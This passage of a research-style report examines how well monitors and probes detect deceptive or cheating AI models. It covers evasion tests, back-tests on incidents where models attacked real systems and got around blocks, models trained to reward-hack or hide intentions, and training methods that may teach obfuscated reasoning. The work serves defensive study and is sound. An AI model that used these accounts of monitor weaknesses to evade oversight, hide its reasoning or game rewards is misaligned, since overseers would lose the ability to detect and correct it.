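The five trained copies had recalls of 80%, 55%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The interval for training is wide because the independent cases are the five copies, not the 300 runs. Treating the runs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of 30% to 41%. The report lists the worst result, 5%, next to the average.

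Training reduced tampering from 40% of runs to 31%, but undetected tampering rose from 2% of runs to about 20%. M lost little of its ability to do honest work, so a broken model doesn't explain the low scores. Resetting the threshold to restore a 1% false positive rate raised average recall only to 47%. A probe retrained on labeled runs from the trained copies caught 84% of new tampering by the same copies. After another 500 steps of training against the retrained probe, its recall fell to 41%.

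The testers conclude that the evidence supports the claim for awareness and instruction, since both intervals lie above 80%, but not for selection or training. They record one assumption, that tampering on the test tasks resembles tampering in M's real work. The laboratory may use the probe to screen runs of this version of M, but may not cite a low score as evidence about a version it selected or trained using the probe.

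## How far can the result of an evasion test be trusted?

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), an AISI case study from November, found that the same monitor's measured miss rate rose from at most 0.5% under two existing baselines to 23.0% as the testers worked harder. The upper figure is imprecise (95% interval 10.8% to 36.8%), but even the bottom of that interval is more than twenty times the baseline figure. On a second set of tasks, most of the miss rates were below 1%, though the highest was 16.2%. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all report tests of this kind when they release models, so readers need to know which of these numbers to believe.

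An evasion test measures how often a monitor misses cases that testers made before anyone had seen the behavior those cases represent. It doesn't measure the miss rate in real use, where a developer wants to know how likely the monitor is to miss the first dangerous thing an agent does after release.

### How test cases differ from real ones

Misbehavior in a test arises differently from real misconduct. A model that has passed its alignment tests rarely misbehaves on its own, so testers have to order or train it to, and the released model might almost never write anything like the resulting output. Testers also work in a safe environment that may not look much like the real one, and they choose the harmful goal, while a real agent may do damage nobody thought to list. Griffin and colleagues point out that misbehavior arising without orders would solve only the first of these problems.

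The way testers make a case can also leave artifacts, features that real misconduct may lack. Some artifacts make the case too easy to detect. If testers order a model to pursue a "side task" and then remove the order from the record, the model may still have written "side task" in its reasoning or in a code comment. Monitors often quote the phrase when they flag such a case. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) used a public set of programs with hidden backdoors. Comments in the code often named the backdoor, an even more obvious clue, so Jha removed all comments before any monitor saw the programs.

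Deleting a phrase is easy, but a model also picks up the general vocabulary of its instructions. If the testers describe the goal as "exfiltrating" a file, the model may use that word too, whereas a model acting on its own might call the same action a backup.

Other artifacts make a case too hard for the monitor. When testers remove the agent's order from the record, the agent appears to be calmly carrying out a task nobody gave it. Griffin and colleagues saw a monitor pass some of these cases, reasoning that the agent must have had an instruction the monitor couldn't see, or had honestly but mistakenly imagined one. Whether this is a real weakness depends on whether agents make that kind of mistake in ordinary use.

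Testers can check a suspected artifact by changing it, leaving the misconduct as it is, and seeing whether the verdict changes. They can also add the same feature to harmless cases, so that it no longer indicates misconduct. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses this second method in a large dataset of honest and false statements, built at the research organization FAR.AI for training probes. Where a model had written its own lies, the researchers added examples it hadn't written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. These checks only work for artifacts somebody has thought of.

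### The legitimacy argument

Griffin and colleagues use the term "legitimacy argument" for an explicit explanation of why results on test cases support a conclusion about real use. In their study, anyone concluding that the true miss rate was near 0.5% would have to explain why the baseline cases resembled real misconduct more than the harder cases did. Results that all agree also need such an argument, because the testers may have tried too few approaches.

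If a monitor for test tampering caught nearly every staged case, the developer could argue that the result applies to real use because real tampering also has to change the tests, the monitor reacts to that change and not to the words around it, and the agent's real projects resemble the test projects. Testers can check the claim about wording by experiment, but the claim about real projects may remain an assumption, as it did in the example of model M. Developers rarely make such arguments explicit, and Griffin and colleagues consider making convincing ones an open problem.

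### A pass may reflect weak testers

The AISI testers had little success against the monitor for several weeks, then found three separate ways past it. With an earlier deadline, they might have reported that the monitor was robust. Results also depend on how much effort outside testers put in. According to METR, people who spent three weeks on the internal monitoring at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI, found new weaknesses each time.

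A report of a pass should therefore describe how long the testers worked and what they tried, and give results for each kind of misconduct. On one kind of sabotage in the AISI study, the monitor missed nothing under three approaches and 74% of cases under a fourth. On a different kind, it missed nothing under the fourth approach but 33% of cases under one of the others. A tester who had tried only one approach would have overlooked a serious weakness on at least one of these kinds of sabotage.

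A test can also overstate how well a monitor works if the agent is less capable than the monitor, as it was in the AISI study. AI companies usually need to watch agents that are at least as capable as their monitors.

### A failure shows what is possible

Testers may also apply pressure that no real training run would. They might give a model detailed help or many attempts to evade the monitor, whereas a careful developer keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward. A high miss rate then shows that a determined search can find cases the monitor misses, but it doesn't show how often a released model will produce them.

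The risk also depends on how often the model misbehaves. With a miss rate of 23%, a million runs would include about 2 undetected cases if the model misbehaved in one run out of 100,000, and 2,300 if it misbehaved in 1% of runs. An evasion test doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves on its own, because the testers cause the misbehavior.

Testers with weeks to work may achieve well beyond what a model can do alone, so a high miss rate is compatible with the judgment in a METR progress report (2026) that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. A model that is able to evade monitors may also never try to.

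In the AISI study, one approach raised the miss rate to 5.1% with what the researchers considered very little effort. The 5.1% is arguably more worrying than the 23.0%, because a developer could plausibly apply a little pressure by accident.

Griffin and colleagues describe a dilemma. The harder the testers push, the easier it is to dismiss a failure as unrealistic, but if they don't push hard, a pass is not very reassuring. This is another reason to settle the claim being tested before running the test.

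### When a worst-case test gives a bound

Defenders of such tests reply that the tests are meant to set an upper limit on the risk, not to predict what will happen. If skilled testers with every advantage can't get past a monitor, a model without those advantages shouldn't be able to either. This reasoning is sound only if the test is at least as hard for the monitor as real use in every way that matters.

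Suppose that real misconduct arises in several ways, that way k accounts for a share wₖ of it, and that the monitor misses a fraction mₖ of those cases. Then

real miss rate = Σₖ wₖ · mₖ ≤ maxₖ mₖ.

The maximum here covers every way real misconduct arises, but testers know only the maximum over the ways they tried. Suppose they tried three and measured miss rates of 1%, 4% and 6%. If a tenth of real misconduct arises in a way they didn't think of, and the monitor misses 90% of it, the real miss rate could be as high as 14.4% (0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 90%).

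A search for failures gives only a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate. Finding a 23% miss rate shows that the worst case is at least about that bad, within sampling error, but the search may have missed something worse.

Testers can put an upper bound on the miss rate when the claim covers a closed set of possibilities. If a developer's claim is only about models from one fixed training procedure, on one fixed population of tasks, testers can repeat the procedure, sample the tasks and calculate an interval for the miss rate. The interval doesn't apply to other procedures or tasks. Some checks also provide a bound by design. If a program the model can't reach compares every test file before and after each run, it will catch every change that remains at the end, whatever the model's reasoning was. Most monitors of reasoning or activations have no comparable guarantee, so a claimed bound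 for them rests on the testers' judgment that they thought of everything important.

An incident Anthropic reported contradicts the idea on which that judgment often rests, that deliberate evasion is harder to catch than anything that happens by accident. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security exercise in which someone had mistakenly left the internet connected. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

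### Back-testing on real incidents

Back-testing means running a monitor on the records of past incidents. It avoids many artifacts because nobody staged the misconduct. Anthropic back-tested several monitors on three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during such exercises. Two of the monitors gave very different results. One, the offline monitor, reads an agent's reasoning and actions afterward. The other, auto mode, comes from Anthropic's coding product and checks each action before the agent carries it out.

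| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions | 55% |
| Internal research model | Caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | 7% |

The percentages are shares of actions, so they don't measure recall over incidents. Blocking 55% of Opus 4.7's actions would probably have prevented the harm, because in a limited number of reruns the model generally stopped attacking the real target after a block. Mythos 5, however, often tried to get around its blocks. A record alone can't show how a model responds to a block, since it contains only what the model did when nothing stopped it.

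A back-test also has to measure false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents, but they also flagged many steps from before the models reached the internet. They flag so much in legitimate security exercises that Anthropic doesn't use them there. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors reliably catch escapes from test environments, but this is weaker evidence because it built them for this kind of failure.

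The incidents are a selected sample, because somebody had to notice them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Its breadth is reassuring, but if Claude misses the same kinds of incidents as the monitor, the sample will tend to leave out those the monitor would have missed.

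Past incidents also come from older models, and Griffin and colleagues note that the most dangerous kind of misconduct may have no past examples. A developer can't reasonably wait for one to occur before testing the monitor.

It is difficult to show that artificial cases are realistic when there are few real ones to compare them with. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect invented citations, found no statistically significant difference between real and artificial examples in features such as title length for six of nine kinds of error. But it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each kind, too few to reveal most differences. To show that the two sets are equivalent, researchers would have to choose in advance how large a difference they could tolerate, then collect enough real cases to rule out anything larger.

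Recreating an incident in a simulation provides more cases but brings back the problem of realism. When Anthropic did this, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their reasoning correctly treated something about the situation as fake.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also train a model to have a known fault, which gives them many cases with labels that don't depend on a monitor. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in place of humans. In one simulation, Anthropic gave models the chance to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of eight production models attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. The variant can supply examples of misconduct for testing a monitor, but its 38% attack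 rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would attack.

Trained models also allow some comparisons that would otherwise be impossible. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, a monitor that read only the denial would have had no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found that probes at their original threshold did barely better than chance on models of this kind, so their negative result was partly due to the probes they used.

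The probe's training data did not come from these two models, so the probe is less likely to have just learned to tell them apart. Training can leave traces that make this easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports on 33 models with narrow training, such as a model taught false facts about baking. Their activations differed from those of the original model even at the start of unrelated web pages, and the differences revealed the subject of the training. An AI investigator that saw these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. A detector could do well on such models by picking up these traces, yet fail on a model that acquired the same fault gradually in ordinary training. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, but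 sometimes kept the model from fully learning the fault.

Training can also make a fault harder to find, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models with harmless quirks. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the better a simple tool for reading activations revealed its quirk (a correlation of 0.76). So artificial models can mislead in either direction. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a trained model shows the fault only when it should, still has its general abilities, and reasons so much like the original that a judge can't tell them apart. They also propose moving its weights part of the way back:

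new weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · trained weights.

The model keeps the full fault when q is 1 and is the original model again when q is 0. A value in between may keep enough of the fault for testing with less damage.

Whether a detection tool appears to work can depend on how the tested models were trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden faults. With its best tool, the investigator identified the fault in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the fault, but in only 58% of attempts across all the models. The tool improved results only modestly on models trained on example conversations.

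Smith and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Once a model has learned to deny a belief, asking it can't confirm that it holds the belief. They suggest using beliefs that also affect what the model does, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes its answers. Even then, the denial may be a trained reflex rather than a plan to deceive.

### Do several indicators solve the problem?

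If no single indicator is reliable, a developer can use several and act when any of them fires. Two indicators that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. If the same cases fooled both, they would still miss 10%. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

joint miss rate = m₁ · m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two indicators each miss 10% of harmful runs and their misses have correlation ρ, the two together miss 1% + 9% · ρ of those runs, or 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Flagging a run whenever either indicator flags it also raises more false alarms, up to 2% of harmless runs if each indicator flags 1%.

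Two unrelated indicators can still miss the same cases, because some cases are harder for both. Suppose a fifth of all cases are hard, and each indicator independently misses half of the hard cases and none of the others. Each indicator then misses 10% of all cases, and both miss the same 5%, which is five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all cases.

Jha studied this with 24 language models that looked for backdoors in code, and described a monitor's score on case i as

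s(i) = λ · d(i) + e(i),

where d(i) is how detectable the case is to monitors in general, λ is how strongly this monitor responds to that, and e(i) is its own error. Better monitors had a higher λ, so they agreed more about which cases looked suspicious. The average correlation between scores was about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent ones from different model families. The better the monitors, the less they gained from being combined. Choosing monitors from different families brought no detectable benefit. Jha cautions that such results depend on which monitors are in the pool, since an apparent effect of model family disappeared when two more joined it. Combining can still pay off for weak monitors. Earlier work that Jha cites found that 94.6% of varied panels of five small monitors beat a single larger one at about the same cost.

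All of Jha's monitors read the same code. Indicators that use different information are more likely to catch what the others miss. In Anthropic's back-test, auto mode did worst on the incident that the offline monitor caught, and the offline monitor did worst on the incident where auto mode blocked the most. *A False Average* describes cheating accompanied by reasoning that someone had rewritten to look innocent. A monitor that read the text had an AUROC of 0.62 on these cases, while probes on the activations of two other models reading the same text reached 0.94 and 0.98. The reason for the difference is unclear, and the probes may have reacted partly to traces of the rewriting. None of these findings shows that the indicators would still miss different cases if a model learned to lower both scores.

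Measuring the overlap requires running both indicators on the same true cases, at their usual thresholds, and counting the cases that both miss. This has to happen at each level of pressure, with the pressure applied to each indicator alone and then to both together. An invented example with 300 cases shows why:

| Pressure | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Share of A's misses that B catches |
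|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 80% |
| Against A only | 150 | 36 | 27 | 18 | 82% |
| Against both | 120 | 120 | 102 | 48 | 15% |

B looks like an excellent backup when only A is under pressure. When both are, B catches almost nothing that A misses, because the pressure then favors whatever lowers both scores at once. A developer who trains against A and keeps B completely separate can use the middle row, but the bottom row applies if B also helps to choose which version to release or if the model has information about both indicators.

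Estimating how often indicators miss together takes many cases. As with a single indicator, zero misses in 300 independent cases would leave an upper bound of about 1% on the joint miss rate. That is no lower than the rate expected if two indicators each miss 10% of cases independently of each other.

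## Can an indicator be used in training and still serve as evidence?

A developer with a good indicator of deception could use it to train the model to be more honest, or reserve it for checking whether the finished model is honest. Using it for training makes it a weaker check, because the model may have learned to lower the score while still lying. Some researchers would keep indicators out of training entirely, while others think that some training signals are worth weakening the check or can avoid most of that weakening.

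### The case for keeping indicators out

When training rewards only the final answer, reasoning affects the reward only by making the answer better or worse. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning to a model's activations in this respect. The reasoning can contain things that the model would lose reward for showing in its output, such as an intention to cheat. OpenAI similarly argues that a model that nobody punishes for its reasoning has no reason to censor it, and that training favors reasoning that helps the model reach its answer. Once a grader scores the reasoning, a passage can earn reward just by looking good.

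Penalties on the answers can also change the reasoning, so the argument is weaker than it seems. But grading the reasoning directly adds pressure that a developer can easily avoid, and it removes a source of evidence that may be hard to replace.

OpenAI's policy is not to grade the chain of thought directly when it trains reasoning models, and it kept this policy after discovering the accidents described earlier. Anthropic seems to have given less weight to preserving monitorable reasoning, which Redwood Research judged had not been a top priority there. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues as individuals, so their signatures don't commit the companies.

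Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability and take it into account, for example by going back to an earlier checkpoint if it falls. They don't recommend a ban, and they accept that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a training method that made the model much safer.

### The case for using them

A monitor makes a model safer only if developers act on its results. If it shows that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs and the developer changes nothing, the released model will probably cheat about as often. Developers who decide not to train on the monitor's results therefore need another way to correct the problems it detects.

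One way to use a monitor in training is to repair the tasks it flags. If the monitor flags a programming task with a test that is easy to rig, an engineer fixes the test, and cheating on that task stops earning reward. No model is scored on its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn, however, that this can still put pressure on the reasoning over several training runs. Suppose that 100 tasks have flawed tests and the model openly plans its cheating on 80 of them. After engineers repair those 80, the next model can earn reward for cheating only on the other 20, where the previous model cheated without mentioning it. If something about those tasks makes it easy to cheat silently, the next model will mostly learn to do that.

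Reasoning may not stay readable even if developers avoid training on it directly. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in which language models drifted away from ordinary English when training rewarded only outcomes. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* mentions that GPT-5 has produced illegible passages in its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to intervene in training to keep reasoning monitorable, or train a second model to translate it.

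A reviewer at Redwood Research examined OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning, and thinks companies and activists would be wrong to focus too heavily on keeping graders from seeing that reasoning. Pressure on answers and training on the outputs of earlier models may well do more damage than a small amount of accidental grading.

Researchers have also tried rewards that are harder to earn by deception than a penalty for being flagged.

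### Rewarding a probe on a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes using probes to reduce false claims in the output of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labeled the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or false. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to locate factual claims and another to estimate whether each claim was false.

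When the second probe fires, Gemma has to reconsider the claim separately and either maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.

The probes that set the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward by obfuscating its own activations. It can still raise its reward by writing text that the probes score incorrectly.

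The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This figure includes generating 32 candidate retractions or corrections for each suspicious claim and using the probes to choose among them. It breaks down as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Reduction in false claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| The model continues its answer after seeing its own corrections | 35 |
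| The corrections themselves resolve false claims | 13 |

Only the first line describes a model that has become more truthful without help from the probes. The original model also showed a reduction of roughly 31% when the same probes flagged where it should reconsider, so perhaps half of the total reduction needed no reinforcement learning.

The researchers looked for evasion in several ways. When they ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and used those scores to choose among the candidates, the share of false claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted hardly changed. The trained model also made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't improved by saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs, which suggests that their general quality was about the same.

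This is encouraging, but the comparison of activations used a single training run and tested only how the probes ranked candidates. In the bluffing experiments described earlier, a probe's threshold became useless even though the probe still ranked cases well. Gemini labeled the training data and also judged the results. If the model learned to write claims that fool Gemini, the evaluation could count them as improvements, although the researchers checked many judgments by hand. Training lasted 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes if trained for longer.

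The probe that detects false claims was never part of the reward, so it can still provide some evidence about the trained model. On that model's activations, 85% to 88% of the probe's flags were correct, and it caught 56% to 61% of the false claims. That recall would be low for a safety monitor, and it isn't clear from these figures alone whether training reduced it.

Such rewards are likely to become popular because they are cheap. The researchers spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

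### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of a different approach, which trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking this way. After the model answers, it is asked to confess any violations. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty.

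The model keeps the reward for its original answer even if it admits to cheating. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line that rewards people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from the offense. They expect an honesty reward to be harder to exploit than an ordinary task reward.

An invented example shows why keeping the original reward is essential. Cheating earns 1 point and an honest confession earns another 0.5:

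| What the model does | Total if confessions are never punished | Total if admitting to cheating costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and confesses | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and denies it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Confessing is the better choice only in the first column. A developer who later used confessions to penalize cheating would be training the model to deny it. The developer therefore needs something other than confession training to correct the misconduct it reveals.

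OpenAI tested confessions on false claims, ignored instructions, hidden agendas and reward hacking. The trained models often admitted to misconduct that their main answers had concealed. But a grader has to judge whether each confession is honest, and if it can detect only some kinds of misconduct, the model can earn full reward by confessing to those and denying the rest. An admission is then fairly good evidence of misconduct, while a denial is much weaker evidence that there was none. To measure how much weaker, testers would need cases of misconduct that the grader couldn't detect but that they could confirm in some other way.

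### Rewarding informative reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* goes further by using a separate stage of training to improve monitoring. The method rewards reasoning that helps predict the model's output, and it doesn't use a monitor or any labels for misconduct.

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. The quantity to increase is the conditional mutual information

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

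where H measures uncertainty. It is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, the researchers sample n attempts at the same prompt and give attempt i the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

The first term inside the brackets measures how likely the model is to write output oᵢ after the reasoning zᵢ from the same attempt. The second measures how likely that output is on average after the reasoning from each of the n attempts. Dividing by the output's length |oᵢ| keeps long outputs from dominating.

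Suppose there are two attempts and each output is one token long. If the first output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other attempt's reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the output is equally likely after both, the reasoning doesn't help predict it, and the reward is zero.

The researchers capped the reward at its 75th percentile for each prompt, so that training would concentrate on the less informative attempts. They also limited how much training could change what the model writes after a given piece of reasoning. Without this limit, the model could develop a private code in which, say, a remark about the weather meant that it would rig the test. Such a code would raise the mutual information but be useless to a monitor.

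They tried the method on models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in three ways. The monitor-pressure case is the one described earlier, in which a small Qwen model had learned to cheat on programming tests without showing it. In another, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played a customer-support agent. It had trained on synthetic documents that first taught it to conceal product defects and then described a monitor that read its reasoning. It learned to hide its intentions although nothing had ever rewarded or penalized its reasoning. Multiplying the rate of misconduct by the monitor's miss rate gives the last row for these two models:

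| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Customer support, before | Customer support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with misconduct | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Recall of the monitor | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Undetected misconduct | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

For customer support, the rates cover only questions about products with a known defect, and misconduct means flatly denying the defect. The model disclosed the defect 98.8% of the time before the researchers taught it to deceive, so the repair was incomplete. The effect of the documents was also hard to reproduce. Qwen3-32B learned to conceal defects but not to obfuscate its reasoning, and a Llama model didn't even learn to conceal defects.

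To check whether the repaired programming model had really changed its reasoning, the researchers had the original, unrepaired model write code from that reasoning. The original model solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the repaired model's 48.2% and far more than the 12% it solved with its own reasoning. The repaired model had mostly learned to reason toward honest solutions, and the original model still interpreted that reasoning the same way.

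The third kind of damage came from training GPT-OSS-120B to keep its reasoning short. A language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compression had lowered the average on a set of difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss. The paper's abstract describes the method as recovering "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which is too strong for this model. The percentages also need confirmation, because an appendix lists scores for what appear to be the same repaired models, and these are lower than the compressed model's scores in the main text. The discrepancy may be due to the judge scoring them separately.

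Monitoring also improved for models that had not been deliberately damaged. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests, then used monitors to predict from part of its reasoning whether it would respond unsafely. The balanced accuracy of two chain-of-thought monitors and an activation probe rose on all three sets, by 3 to 11 percentage points, to between 66% and 80%.

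Raising the mutual information doesn't have to help with the behavior a developer cares about. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows why. Let Y be a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Only the first term on the right concerns cheating. Training can raise the total by increasing only the second term, for example if the reasoning describes the program's layout in more detail but never mentions that the program cheats.

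The easiest way to make reasoning informative may be to repeat the answer in it. Several published examples of the repaired customer-support model's reasoning end by stating the final answer. The monitor in that test couldn't see the answer, so the repetition could account for part of its higher recall. A monitor that sees the output would gain less. It is also uncertain how much more the repaired reasoning influences the answer. In the compressed model, the share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that measurably changed the answer rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

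Training for monitorability did not noticeably improve the model's control over its reasoning, a side effect that could have helped it hide things later. Compression had raised controllability, adjusted for length, from 3.2% to 6.1%, and it stayed at 6% to 7% after the repair.

Nobody has yet tested whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. The researchers also list tests on stronger agents with naturally occurring failures as future work. Until someone runs those tests, the method is best treated as a way to restore a damaged indicator, which then needs to be validated again.

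### Held-out indicators and how they wear out

A developer who trains on one indicator can keep another out of training and model selection. The held-out indicator provides evidence about the finished model because nothing in development favored models that score well on it. It works best if it uses different information from the training indicator.

Keeping an indicator out of the reward isn't enough to preserve its value as evidence if the developer keeps revising the model in response to the indicator's results, as in the earlier example of repeated audits. In a related example from Redwood Research, training on honeypots, or on examples that resemble them, may teach a model to recognize tests, which would make its good behavior in later honeypots weaker evidence.

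*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a formal statistical model of part of this problem. An analyst holds out some data to check findings, then uses the results to choose the next question. After enough rounds, the findings fit chance patterns in the held-out data. The paper's algorithm compares the answers from the analyst's working data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the working answer, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The analyst can safely ask a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number produce differences above the threshold.

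For a safety indicator, this protects a set of test cases from overuse, so a measured flag rate of 2% will be close to the rate on new cases of the same kind. A model with that flag rate may still behave badly, because repeated selection can favor misconduct that the indicator misses.

A simple bound covers both problems. Suppose a developer consults the indicator k times during development and gets only a yes or a no each time. Let q be the chance of ending up with a model that misbehaves undetected if coin flips had supplied the answers instead. The coins would match the indicator's real answers with probability 1/2ᵏ, so

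chance of an undetected bad model ≤ 2ᵏ · q.

With q at 0.1%, the limit is 3.2% after 5 consultations and 12.8% after 7. After 10, it exceeds 100% and provides no assurance. This is a worst case, and real indicators probably become unreliable more slowly. But q is rarely known, and the limit rises faster for an indicator that returns a detailed score than for one that returns a yes or a no. If an indicator is part of the reward in a long training run and scores every attempt, there is no useful limit.

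A developer can slow the loss of an indicator's value as evidence by logging every use, telling the training team only whether the model passed, and saving at least one indicator for a single reading at the end. If the model fails that reading and the developer revises it, the saved indicator has influenced the model, so a second reading is weaker evidence.

### What each option leaves for judging the model

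| Option | What the indicator shows about the finished model | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the indicator out of training | It can be good evidence if recall is still high | A new measurement of recall, since the signal may have drifted |
| Repair the tasks it flags | It becomes weaker evidence with each round of repairs | A record of the repairs and a second indicator |
| Penalize flagged runs | A low score is weak evidence, since training favored it | Ground truth, or a held-out indicator that reads something else |
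| Reward a probe on a frozen copy | The probe may still rank cases well, but the model may have learned text that it misjudges | A judge of the text that played no part in training |
| Reward honest confessions | An admission is useful evidence, but a denial is weak | Checks on runs where the model denied misconduct |
| Reward informative reasoning | Monitors that played no part in training can still provide evidence | A new validation, including a test under pressure |

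Whether to train on an indicator depends on how else the developer could detect the behavior. When a model rigs software tests, it leaves traces in the code, so a developer can use a monitor's verdicts in training and still check the code afterward for cheating. For a hidden aim that the model hasn't yet acted on, a probe or the model's written reasoning may be the only evidence. Training on that evidence could leave the developer with no way to tell whether the aim is gone.
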